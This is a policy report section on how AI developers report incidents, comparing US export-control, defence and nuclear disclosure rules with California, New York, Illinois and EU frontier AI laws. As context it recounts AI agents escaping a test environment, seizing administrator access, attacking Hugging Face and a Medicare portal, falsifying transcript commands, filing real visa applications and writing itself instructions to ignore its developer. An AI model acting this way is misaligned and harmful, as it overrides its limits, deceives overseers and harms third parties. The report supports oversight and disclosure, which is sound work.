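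Keeping the logs independent of the developer is harder than storing them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a protected log still requires trust in the operator if the operator controls it. Google runs its models in its own data centres, Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. A provider that has invested billions of dollars in a developer has some reason to overlook a gap in that developer's logs. It would be better for the provider to store the encrypted copies and for a regulator or neutral body to receive the daily root. That body would need only 32 bytes a day from each developer, and it could not use those bytes to read the logs.

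## Incident disclosure in defence and export-controlled work

American companies that make weapons, or civilian goods with military uses, have reported their own failures to the government for decades, often involving material they could not show the public. The same rules apply to a frontier developer that takes on defence work or handles controlled technical data. They mostly concern unauthorised access to information and computer systems, so they cover an AI agent's dangerous behaviour only if it also caused a leak or a breach.

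### Six reporting rules

The two export disclosure rules in the table invite companies to report their own violations. The other four require reports.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Protection for the company's secrets | Effect on penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms exports (22 CFR 127.12) | A suspected violation of the arms export rules | Immediately; full account within 60 days | State Department | Limits on public release, though settlements are public | May reduce them; silence counts against the company |
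| Dual-use exports (15 CFR 764.5) | A suspected violation of the rules on civilian goods with military uses | As soon as possible; full account within 180 days if significant | Commerce Department | Largely exempt from public records requests, though settlements are public | Usually reduces them; deliberate silence can raise them |
| Proscribed countries (22 CFR 126.1) | A proposed or actual transfer of arms or arms data to a listed country | Immediately | State Department | Same as for arms exports | No reduction promised |
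| Defence cyber incidents (DFARS 252.204-7012) | Network activity that affects a system holding sensitive unclassified defence information | 72 hours from discovery | Defense Department | The government must guard trade secrets but may share them for listed purposes | No reduction promised; a report alone does not prove poor security |
| Cleared contractors (32 CFR 117.8) | Loss or suspected compromise of classified information, among other things | Promptly; final report after the investigation | The agency that oversees the contractor's clearance, and the FBI for suspected espionage or sabotage | The contractor marks classified and confidential parts | No reduction promised; the report names the person responsible |
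| Nuclear plants (10 CFR 50.72, 50.73 and 73.1200) | Emergencies, failures of safety systems and security events | 15 minutes to eight hours; written report within 60 days | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The commission withholds security details | Credit for finding and fixing a problem unprompted |

The arms rules cover items designed for military use and the technical data about them. Under the State Department's *22 CFR Part 127*, a company that discovers a violation should notify the department immediately, then explain within 60 days why, when, where and how it happened. The full account identifies everyone involved and describes the corrective steps and any internal discipline. A responsible official certifies that it is true. The department may reduce the penalty for a company that discloses, but it does not promise to and can still refer the case to prosecutors. The civil penalty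 can reach $1,271,078 for each violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

Anyone who knows, or has reason to know, of a transfer of arms data to a proscribed country, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, must tell the State Department immediately. The duty also covers proposed transfers, so some near misses must be reported too.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives companies more time. BIS's *§ 764.5 Voluntary self-disclosure* separates minor violations from significant ones. A company may combine a quarter's minor violations in one short report, and BIS usually closes the matter within 60 days with a warning letter or no action. For a significant violation, the company sends a brief notice and then has 180 days to investigate and submit a full account. If it meets that deadline, everything in the account counts as disclosed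 on the date of the first notice, including violations the company found while investigating.

Both export agencies give credit for a disclosure only if it arrives before the government has learned much the same information from someone else and opened an inquiry. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI might have received no credit for disclosing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had gone to the police before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible.

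Many defence contractors must also accept a contract clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). It defines a cyber incident as actions through computer networks that compromise a system or could harm it or the information on it. The definition does not require an attacker, so an AI agent could cause a cyber incident on its own. In the invented case of the air force's ordering agent, deleting forty orders from the log would probably count as one if the log was on an unclassified system that held sensitive defence information. The contractor would have to report the incident within 72 hours, preserve copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days and give Pentagon investigators further access on request.

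The clause protects some of the contractor's secrets better than others. The Pentagon must guard trade secrets and disclose as little of them as possible when it shares information with, for example, other organisations at risk. But the clause treats the incident report as information created for the Pentagon, which may use it for any lawful government purpose. A cautious contractor would therefore keep the report short and explain the cause later, making the report less useful to anyone hoping to learn from the incident.

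The eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* also requires a contractor with a clearance to start an inquiry immediately if it suspects a loss of classified information, and to report promptly if the inquiry confirms the loss. The final report gives the name and social security number of the person mainly responsible, and any disciplinary action. This rule puts security ahead of the candour that NASA encourages by deleting names from pilots' reports.

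Cleared contractors must also report cyber incidents on classified systems immediately. The rule then entitles Pentagon investigators only to the access they need to determine whether defence information left the contractor's network and, if so, which information. They could establish that an AI agent had copied out a missile design, but the rule would not entitle them to examine how the developer had trained the agent.

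Nuclear reporting comes closest to what AI safety needs, because it covers equipment failures and operators' mistakes even when nothing was stolen. Under the rules in force in 2025, a plant's operator must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event's severity, and within about 15 minutes if the plant is under attack. For many events, the operator must also send a written account of the causes and repairs within 60 days. The commission posts most safety notices online. The law forbids it to publish details that would help an attacker, such as how guards and alarms work, so the public learns much less about security events.

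### What companies gain by disclosing

Violations of the arms rules probably outnumber disclosures, but nobody knows by how much. The State Department's *Disclosure of Violations of the Arms Export Control Act* (2026), a notice about paperwork, estimates 600 disclosures from 14,500 potential disclosers, both people and companies, or about 4%. Many of the others may have had nothing to report. The department also estimates that a disclosure takes ten hours, which seems low for a thorough investigation.

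Disclosures of dual-use violations increased after BIS changed its policies. JD Supra's *Commerce Department Updated its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for Export Controls Violations* reports that BIS received 80% more disclosures of serious violations in the 2023 fiscal year than in 2022. BIS itself reported nearly 30% more significant disclosures in the twelve months after a set of policy changes than in the twelve months before. One of those changes was to treat deliberately not disclosing a violation as an aggravating factor. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporters Under Increasing Pressure to Disclose Violations* cites an official who said that an earlier change, the fast track for minor violations, sped up decisions but did not affect the number of disclosures.

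Some of the increase in disclosures may reflect an increase in violations. The United States imposed sweeping export controls on Russia in 2022, which gave companies many more rules to follow. The increase therefore does not by itself show that companies respond more to the threat of a larger fine than to convenience.

The benefit of disclosure is easiest to measure in fines. BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) sets the starting fine in an ordinary case at up to half the transaction's value if the company disclosed the violation, and up to the full value if it did not. Officials then adjust the fine for other factors. Until 2024, BIS also capped the starting fine at $125,000 for disclosed violations and $250,000 for others, so a company that disclosed an illegal $100 million sale faced a starting fine of at most $125,000.

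A company that makes an illegal shipment worth $10 million faces a starting fine of up to $5 million if it discloses the shipment, or up to $10 million if it stays silent and BIS finds out. If both fines are at their maximum, disclosure lowers the company's expected fine only when the chance of discovery exceeds 50%. If BIS doubled the second fine to $20 million, the legal maximum for this shipment, because the silence was deliberate, that threshold would fall to 25%.

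In practice the threshold is probably much lower, because most disclosures seem to lead to no fine. If one disclosure in ten led to the full $5 million fine, the expected cost of disclosing would be $500,000. Disclosing would then be cheaper on average than staying silent whenever the chance of discovery exceeded 5%, or 2.5% with the doubled fine.

The best figures on outcomes are old. BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure Cases* covers disclosures that BIS received and resolved in the 2005 fiscal year. BIS found no violation in 55% of them and sent a warning letter in nearly all the rest. Export Law Blog cautioned that BIS had resolved only 208 of the 367 disclosures filed since 2004, and the difficult cases may have been among those still pending. The blog also reproduced figures for 58 penalty cases from 2004 to 2006 that began with a disclosure, and in six of them the company paid more than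 half the maximum fine.

Recent cases also show that disclosure helps but does not guarantee leniency. In April 2025 the Justice Department declined to prosecute the Universities Space Research Association, which had disclosed that a former employee wilfully sent flight-control software to a Chinese university (Linklaters' *The DOJ's National Security Division demonstrates continued willingness to issue declinations*). BIS's *Export Enforcement*, a review of 2024, lists a $5.8 million penalty against TE Connectivity, an electronics company that had disclosed shipments of low-level items to buyers linked to Chinese military programmes.

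A company can sometimes still get credit for cooperating after the government learns of its violations from another source. Winston & Strawn's *Whether to Voluntarily Disclose Potential ITAR Violations and the Lesson from L3Harris* describes the case of L3Harris, a defence contractor. The State Department apparently learned of violations by the company from a Pentagon agency. The department ordered L3Harris to explain them. L3Harris then voluntarily disclosed other violations, and the department counted its cooperation in its favour.

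Deciding where to disclose has also become harder. In March 2026 the Justice Department asked companies to report possible crimes under the export laws directly to its National Security Division. *NSD Flags Its Role as the Front Door* (Mukhi, 2026) advises that companies may need to report to the prosecutors as well as to their usual regulator. A developer that tells only BIS could therefore get a smaller fine but miss the best terms on prosecution.

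### When showing someone a log is an export

Both sets of export rules cover goods and files that leave the country, and also the release of controlled technical information to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. If an engineer in San Francisco lets a visiting British colleague read a controlled log on a screen, the engineer has exported it to Britain. The reasoning is that people can take knowledge home with them. US citizens, permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum do not count as foreign persons.

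Under the dual-use rules, showing technology to a foreign person is an export to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while under the arms rules, showing them technical data is an export to every country where they have ever held citizenship or have permanent residence. Suppose a British evaluator gave up Chinese citizenship ten years ago. Showing this person dual-use technology is an export to Britain, but showing them arms data is an export to both Britain and China. Because China is a proscribed country, the company would also have to tell the State Department about the arms data export immediately.

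Export controls affect a developer's own investigation, even before outsiders are involved. The person who built the monitoring system may be a foreign person who is not allowed to see the log showing how the system failed. The company may need a licence to share the log with them, or may have to ask someone who knows the system less well to investigate.

The dual-use rules generally don't cover information that a company has published, so a developer could need a licence to show a file privately to one British evaluator but not to post it online. This is a gap, because publishing a file that describes a working attack would be far more dangerous than showing it to one evaluator. The arms rules are stricter about publishing.

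### A report to London and Brussels

Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased model for a company that makes military drones. The model is supposed to summarise maintenance records, but it works out how to take over the drone's control link and writes down the steps. The transcript quotes the drone's specifications, which are arms data. The developer wants to report the incident to the UK AI Security Institute, which tests the developer's models, and to the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

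Whether it needs a licence depends on which part of the file it sends.

| Part of the file | To the British institute | To the EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| The date, the model's name, and the fact that it devised an attack nobody had asked for | No licence | No licence |
| How the developer's monitoring missed it | Usually no licence | Usually no licence |
| Dual-use technology in the transcript | Often no licence, because the US relaxed its rules for Britain in 2024 | Depends on the technology and the readers' nationalities |
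| The drone's specifications and the steps of the attack | A State Department licence, unless a 2024 exemption for approved British users applies | A State Department licence |
| Anything classified | Through government channels | Through government channels |

The developer can send the first two parts the same day, and they contain most of what either office needs to judge how serious the incident is. Neither office could reproduce the attack, but an evaluator could test whether the model devises attacks on an invented drone. If it does, the institute has confirmed the dangerous ability without seeing any arms data.

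Getting a licence would take too long for an urgent warning. BIS took an average of 62 days to process roughly 30,500 dual-use applications in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, though this case would need a licence from the State Department instead. It would probably be quicker to give the full file to CAISI, the American government's testing institute, and let officials arrange what they can share with their British counterparts. EU law obliges the AI Office to keep companies' secrets, but that obligation does not replace an American licence.

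Recipients also have to be careful about who sees the data. If the British institute received arms data under a licence and showed it to an Indian colleague, that could count as a further transfer under the American rules and need its own permission. The AI Office employs people from many EU countries, so its licence would have to cover a range of nationalities. If the developer sent the whole transcript to Brussels by mistake, it would have to report that to the State Department as a separate incident.

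### Which AI technology needs a licence

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a rule that for the first time required licences to export the weights of some AI models. It covered models whose weights were not freely available and that were trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which only the largest training runs would have exceeded. The rule made exceptions for the United States' closest allies. Most of its requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025.

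Days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. BIS's annual report describes the step as "non-enforcement" and a "rescission plan", and its list of regulatory changes up to September 2025 includes a press release about the plan but no formal repeal. The unenforced rule therefore still poses more risk to developers than having no rule, though less than an active one.

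By late 2026 no replacement rule for weights appears to have taken effect, so a developer can usually send ordinary weights to a British or European evaluator without a special licence. It still cannot send them to embargoed countries or blacklisted buyers, or for use in weapons of mass destruction. The arms rules can also apply to a model built specifically for a weapon, or to controlled technical data in its training files and answers. Exports of the most powerful AI chips remain tightly controlled. The same annual report mentions a criminal case over $2.5 billion of servers that the defendants allegedly diverted to China.

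The position could change quickly. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and a member of President Trump's task force on super intelligence, vowed in October 2026 to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government. The threat is credible because BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without writing a general rule. Deemed-export rules could also affect which of the company's employees can work on its models.

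The threat of new controls might persuade a developer to hand over evidence when officials ask for it. It could also discourage voluntary reports, because officials could cite a frank account of a dangerous capability to justify a new control. If the government wants both cooperation and candour, it should promise not to base a licence requirement on a voluntary report alone, unless the danger is serious and immediate.

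China proposed its own controls in the same month. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that a draft list of 16 October covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

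Foreign evaluators could still test a restricted Chinese model from outside, but might struggle to get its weights or an explanation of how its developer trained it. A developer with staff in the United States and China might need US permission to send a log to China and Chinese permission to send the analysis back.

### What an AI safety rule could borrow

As far as the public record shows, most of the AI incidents companies disclosed in 2026 would not have triggered any of these rules. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but there is no sign that they took defence information. The model that wrote itself instructions to ignore its developer transferred nothing to anyone, and the false police tip contained no controlled data. An AI rule therefore needs a trigger based on what the system did, such as the federal definition of a control incident. Ortega proposes a broader trigger, based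 on the developer's national security case, which would also cover some near misses.

BIS's system of a short notice followed by a full account would work well for AI incidents. A developer could send basic facts within a day or two and receive credit from that date for anything it found later, so it would have no reason to wait until it understood the cause, and less reason to guess. OpenAI's first explanation of why its agents attacked was partly wrong, and it took a month to publish a better one, which a 60-day or 180-day deadline would have allowed. Quarterly bundles would suit minor events, which are too numerous for any agency to read one at a time.

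Under the export rules, anyone who has made a statement to BIS must also correct it in writing as soon as they learn that a material fact has changed, according to BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*. OpenAI did not add to its July 2026 statement about upcoming models and the Hugging Face breach until August. A similar duty could have shortened that wait if OpenAI had made the July statement to a regulator and the regulator had considered the addition material.

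BIS also bars a company that knows an item has left the country illegally from servicing, selling or moving it without permission, except to bring it home. An AI regulator could similarly require permission to restart a test after a serious control incident. Under such a rule, an outside engineer might have asked whether blocking one weakness was enough before OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. But the regulator would have to answer within a few days, or companies would become reluctant to report anything that could halt their work.

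Defence contracts offer a good model for preserving evidence, because the contractor's duty begins when it discovers the incident, without waiting for a request from investigators. The ninety-day preservation period is too short for AI incidents, since an inspector's security clearance can take many months. The Pentagon's right of access also needs to be broader, because investigators who may ask only whether information escaped cannot find out why an AI agent ignored its instructions.

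Reduced penalties for disclosure would be harder to copy. An exporter that discloses a violation reduces a fine it already faces, but many control incidents break no particular law, so the developer may have no fine to reduce. Legislators could instead penalise a deliberate decision not to report a serious incident, as BIS now does indirectly. As with a safe harbour, the law would also have to require regular log searches, because a developer that never looked for incidents would not have deliberately decided to leave one unreported.

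The dual-use rules already contain an exemption that could serve as a model for reports to foreign evaluators. They control some technology for hacking tools, but not when people share it with those responsible for fixing a problem, either to report a security weakness or to respond to a cyber incident. Governments agreed to this exemption after security researchers warned that licence requirements would delay urgent repairs. The United States could write a similar one for AI control incidents and name the foreign institutes that may receive the information. The new exemption should probably exclude weapon designs and full sets of model weights, which an institute rarely needs in the first few days.

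Finally, a developer should not have to work out which of several agencies to tell first. The drone transcript could require reports to the Pentagon and the agency that oversees the developer's clearance, and accidentally sending a copy to Brussels would add reports to the State Department and perhaps the Justice Department. Each agency wants different facts by a different date. One secure form could collect the common facts and send each agency only the parts it may see, with a single time of receipt that all of them accept. Drawing on the nuclear commission's practice, agencies could publish a short notice of the event by default and require officials to justify each detail they remove.

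## Reporting laws for frontier AI and their secrecy exemptions

Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report certain safety failures. The EU's AI Act has imposed a similar duty since August 2025. Under these laws, the duty to report depends on what an AI system does, whereas under the defence and export rules it mostly depends on whether protected information leaked. But the state laws set a high threshold, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concluded in late November 2026 that no model's escape from its test environment had yet clearly met it.

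### What each law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the law firm Wiley describes the final version in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, explains how developers can comply.

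| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or infringement of fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from when the company has good reason to believe an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
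| Contents | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | The same four items | Under the code, also the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the response |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater |
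| Public requests for the report | Exempt | At least the state's usual exemption for trade secrets | Officials may refuse to protect commercial interests, unless the public interest is stronger |
| Onward sharing | Legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies | Other government agencies | EU and national authorities; foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta report that it sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and defines an incident essentially as California's law does. Its main addition is the annual audit.

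If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and New York also require a developer to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, separately from the fuller report.

California requires only four items in a report, and IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guides, lists the same four for New York. None of them concerns the incident's cause or repair. A developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report but doesn't have to. American exporters, by contrast, must correct a material statement to their regulator. New York's new office can demand more by writing rules, which could cover what a company must disclose after an incident. The EU code asks for an initial report, regular updates and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, which gives the company time to investigate the cause.

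The American fines are small relative to large developers' revenue. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but only up to $1 million for a first violation in California. California's fine applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

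### Did the Hugging Face breach qualify?

The three states recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

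California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

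When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the breach could qualify only as deception. Arnold and Llerena checked the breach against each part of that definition in July 2026 and doubted that it met them all. The table adds evidence published by OpenAI and METR in August.

| Part of the definition | Reasons to think the breach met it | Reasons for doubt |
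|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Agents used a forbidden message board, and some falsified commands in their own transcripts | The known falsifications were small and obvious, and the agents may just have tried every way to complete the task |
| Used to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents escaped the test environment and took administrator control of OpenAI's systems | Breaking through a barrier does not necessarily deceive anyone |
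| Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | The test called for hacking practice targets, not for deception or an attack on a real company | OpenAI had asked for offensive hacking and switched off some safeguards |
| Demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | About 700 agents joined an attack that no person had requested | The harm was a long way from 50 deaths or $1 billion |

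The falsified commands make the case for deception stronger than it was in July. The weakest part is still the claim that the incident increased catastrophic risk, partly because the law does not say what the increase should be measured against. The breach arguably qualifies if the comparison is with what OpenAI believed about its models in June, but probably doesn't if the incident has to make mass casualties noticeably more likely.

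California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. That is a reasonable reading of the text, though another official could have concluded the opposite.

The definition is hard to satisfy because an event must meet all four parts. Suppose a lawyer thinks an event has a 40% chance of demonstrating increased catastrophic risk and a 70% chance of meeting each of the other three parts. If these chances are independent, the event has about a 14% chance of qualifying (0.7³ × 0.4). The company's own lawyers are usually the first to decide whether an event qualifies.

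Arnold and Llerena also object that nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or what the event implies about future risk, without the information the report is supposed to provide. They would require reports of events that were unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or exposed safety failures. Theft of a model or loss of control over it would count even if nobody was hurt. GovAI would add near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

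A broader definition would make the deadline much more important. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. If it had been required to report this, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, nine days after it began.

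### Why similar events may escape EU law

OpenAI notified the EU AI Office of the breach. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged the notice insufficient and opened an investigation. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's investigation began.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it did, but warn that future incidents may not be reportable. Fischer and Presta consider the question unsettled, because the breach caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they are not binding.

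An incident that involved only an unreleased model might also fall outside the Act, which does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. Companies that sign the code of practice commit to managing risks throughout a model's life, so the code may cover some of these incidents. But signing is voluntary, and Meta declined.

Two other cases from 2026 show how much freedom companies still have over when and how they report incidents. One of OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI took a month to inform the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test run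 by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

The table gives a rough assessment of how several incidents would fare under each definition.

| Incident | State definition | EU definition | Federal definition of a control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | California said no | Disputed | Yes |
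| An OpenAI model writes itself instructions to ignore its developer | Possibly deception, but the catastrophic risk is doubtful | Probably not | Probably |
| An Anthropic model files 20 real visa applications | No | Probably not | Probably |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into the Medicare portal | Probably not | Possibly, as a cybersecurity breach | Yes, if nobody instructed it |

The federal definition fits these events best, but it appears only in voluntary guidance. The two binding definitions rely heavily on harm that has already happened, but a warning system should help prevent harm.

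### Who may read a report

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. From 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary with companies' names removed.

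So far there may be little to summarise. If only one or two developers have filed reports, combining the reports will hardly hide who filed them, and the office may have to leave out most of the detail to protect trade secrets. New York's first summary is not due until January 2028.

California's exemption also does not bind a federal agency that receives a copy of a report. A journalist could request that copy under the federal Freedom of Information Act, whose Exemption 4 would probably protect trade secrets but perhaps not everything else.

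State laws also require large developers to send officials summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI models. These summaries could include worrying results that never led to a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena criticise Illinois's limits on sharing the summaries and say the information is much less useful if it stays in one state agency. Few state officials have the expertise or clearances to judge a threat to national security.

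Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. Its fifth paragraph lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under an agreement that guarantees adequate protection. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision, because the AI Office may soon hold information that American officials lack. An agreement should specify which agencies may read a report and whether they may use it to punish the developer. Otherwise, a company that expects American officials to receive its report might be less candid with the AI Office.

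SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. In the invented case of the air force's ordering agent, a contract that forbade any disclosure to the state would override the duty to report. The state might then never learn of the incident, even if the developer could have written a short report without classified details.

### Trade secrets

Developers have more to redact from the safety frameworks and risk summaries they must publish than from a four-item incident report. SB 53 lets them remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Hattingh argued in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025) that similar clauses in four state bills could let companies avoid scrutiny.

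A genuine trade secret may also be something the public needs to know. Hattingh imagines a developer with a new safety test so simple that a rival could copy it after learning the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole test, and readers could not then judge whether it showed that the model was safe.

A company could also claim trade secrecy to avoid embarrassment. The legal category is broad and might include the computing power behind a model, an approach that failed, or the fact that a model has gained a certain ability. Often a court decides whether something qualifies only after someone sues. Companies have made broad trade secrecy claims about fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and software used in criminal sentencing.

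Hattingh also worries that generous protection now could make stricter laws difficult later. Under the US Constitution, the government must pay compensation if it takes private property for public use, and trade secrets count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide company challenged a law that let officials publish its safety data. The Supreme Court held that disclosure would be a taking if the company had submitted the data under a promise of secrecy, but not if it had submitted them after the promise ended. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on disclosing cigarette ingredients. Hattingh points out that the court found a reasonable expectation of secrecy without any explicit promise.

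This reasoning could apply to incident reports. California currently exempts them from public records requests by statute. If the legislature later decided to publish old reports, the companies that filed them could argue that the state had promised to keep their secrets. Reports filed after a change in the law would be easier to publish, so states should settle the rules on publication before many reports accumulate.

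Under California's SB 53, a company that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. But the law does not expressly give any official the right to read that version. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's original law would have let the attorney general see unredacted safety plans. The final version makes the new office responsible for receiving developers' reports.

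### When confidentiality is justified

California's legislature kept incident reports confidential because publication could threaten public safety or interfere with the response. This is a good reason to withhold the steps of an attack while other companies are still vulnerable. A report may also contain private information about victims, who did not choose to be involved.

Confidentiality also makes broader reporting duties easier to accept. Arnold and Llerena argue that companies should report many more events in more detail, and that this requires clear rules to protect confidential information. If developers expected all their near misses to be publicized, they would have a reason to stop looking for them.

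These arguments are much stronger against immediate publication than against letting officials read the evidence. They also weaken with time, because attackers gain less from a description of a flaw once every affected company has fixed it. A training method, however, may stay valuable for years.

Hattingh proposes barring developers from withholding a trade secret if the public needs that information in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them. Developers could still redact information for other reasons, such as public safety. A developer would send its proposed redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them. The developer could then defend a redaction or suggest another way to convey the same information.

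In its report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained the model, calling them intellectual property. Hattingh's proposed rule would probably not require OpenAI to publish the training recipe, but it might require the company to state whether training had rewarded cheating and whether staff had noticed. Those facts matter for understanding the cause of the breach, and a competitor could do little with them.

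Most attorneys general would need technical help to judge such claims, perhaps from an independent reviewer like the one suggested above for disputed passages in audits. The annual auditors in Illinois are less suitable because developers choose them, and Hattingh doubts that private auditors would have the interest or expertise to resolve trade secret disputes. The reviewer would also need a short deadline, since a company could otherwise keep something secret for months by contesting every paragraph.

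### What the White House can demand

In late September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Fischer and Presta describe it as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The phrase suggests that the accord itself sets no legal penalty, although a regulator might treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

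The president's Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure in October, after Anthropic revealed the visa applications. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notice, inadequate repairs or a failure to take responsibility. But a presidential task force cannot make reporting a legal duty, and it cannot fine companies that stay silent. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts. The main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted on its own.

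The task force still has considerable influence because its leaders hold senior posts in agencies that buy from AI companies or can restrict their business. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It also agreed to commission a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability". According to a White House account cited by Stan, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

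Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who vowed to use export controls against AI companies that do not cooperate, is responsible for designing the reporting channel. Stan writes that the channel should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Michael could arrange a quick response to a national security threat. But a company may hesitate to admit its mistakes to an official whose department may also be its customer, and Michael, like NIST, could not make promises on behalf of other agencies.

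The day after the task force adopted its charter, NIST, NSA and CISA released guidance with ten voluntary practices for control incidents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes that the guidance particularly concerns unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards, which the state laws often don't cover.

The guidance asks a developer to prepare for reporting before anything goes wrong. It should decide what counts as an incident or a near miss, create a scale of severity, rehearse its response and give outsiders a way to report problems. After an incident, the developer should:

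1. Preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and analyse the root cause.
2. Stop the unwanted activity.
3. Check and strengthen containment before letting the agents run again.
4. Coordinate with the organisations affected.
5. Notify the government.
6. Share information publicly.

These steps need not happen in this order, since a victim may need a warning while the investigation continues. Hoefer adds that the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs and after-action reports, and creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies. Johnson reports that it also asks executives to learn the risks and then take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project. Approving a restart in writing would make it harder for an executive to deny later that they knew about the earlier alarms.

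The guidance also recommends that developers work with independent auditors. According to Johnson, critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too much on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the two companies do not use established incident response firms. Those firms know how to preserve evidence and trace a break-in, but they may know less about why a model cheats. A serious investigation would therefore benefit from both kinds of expertise.

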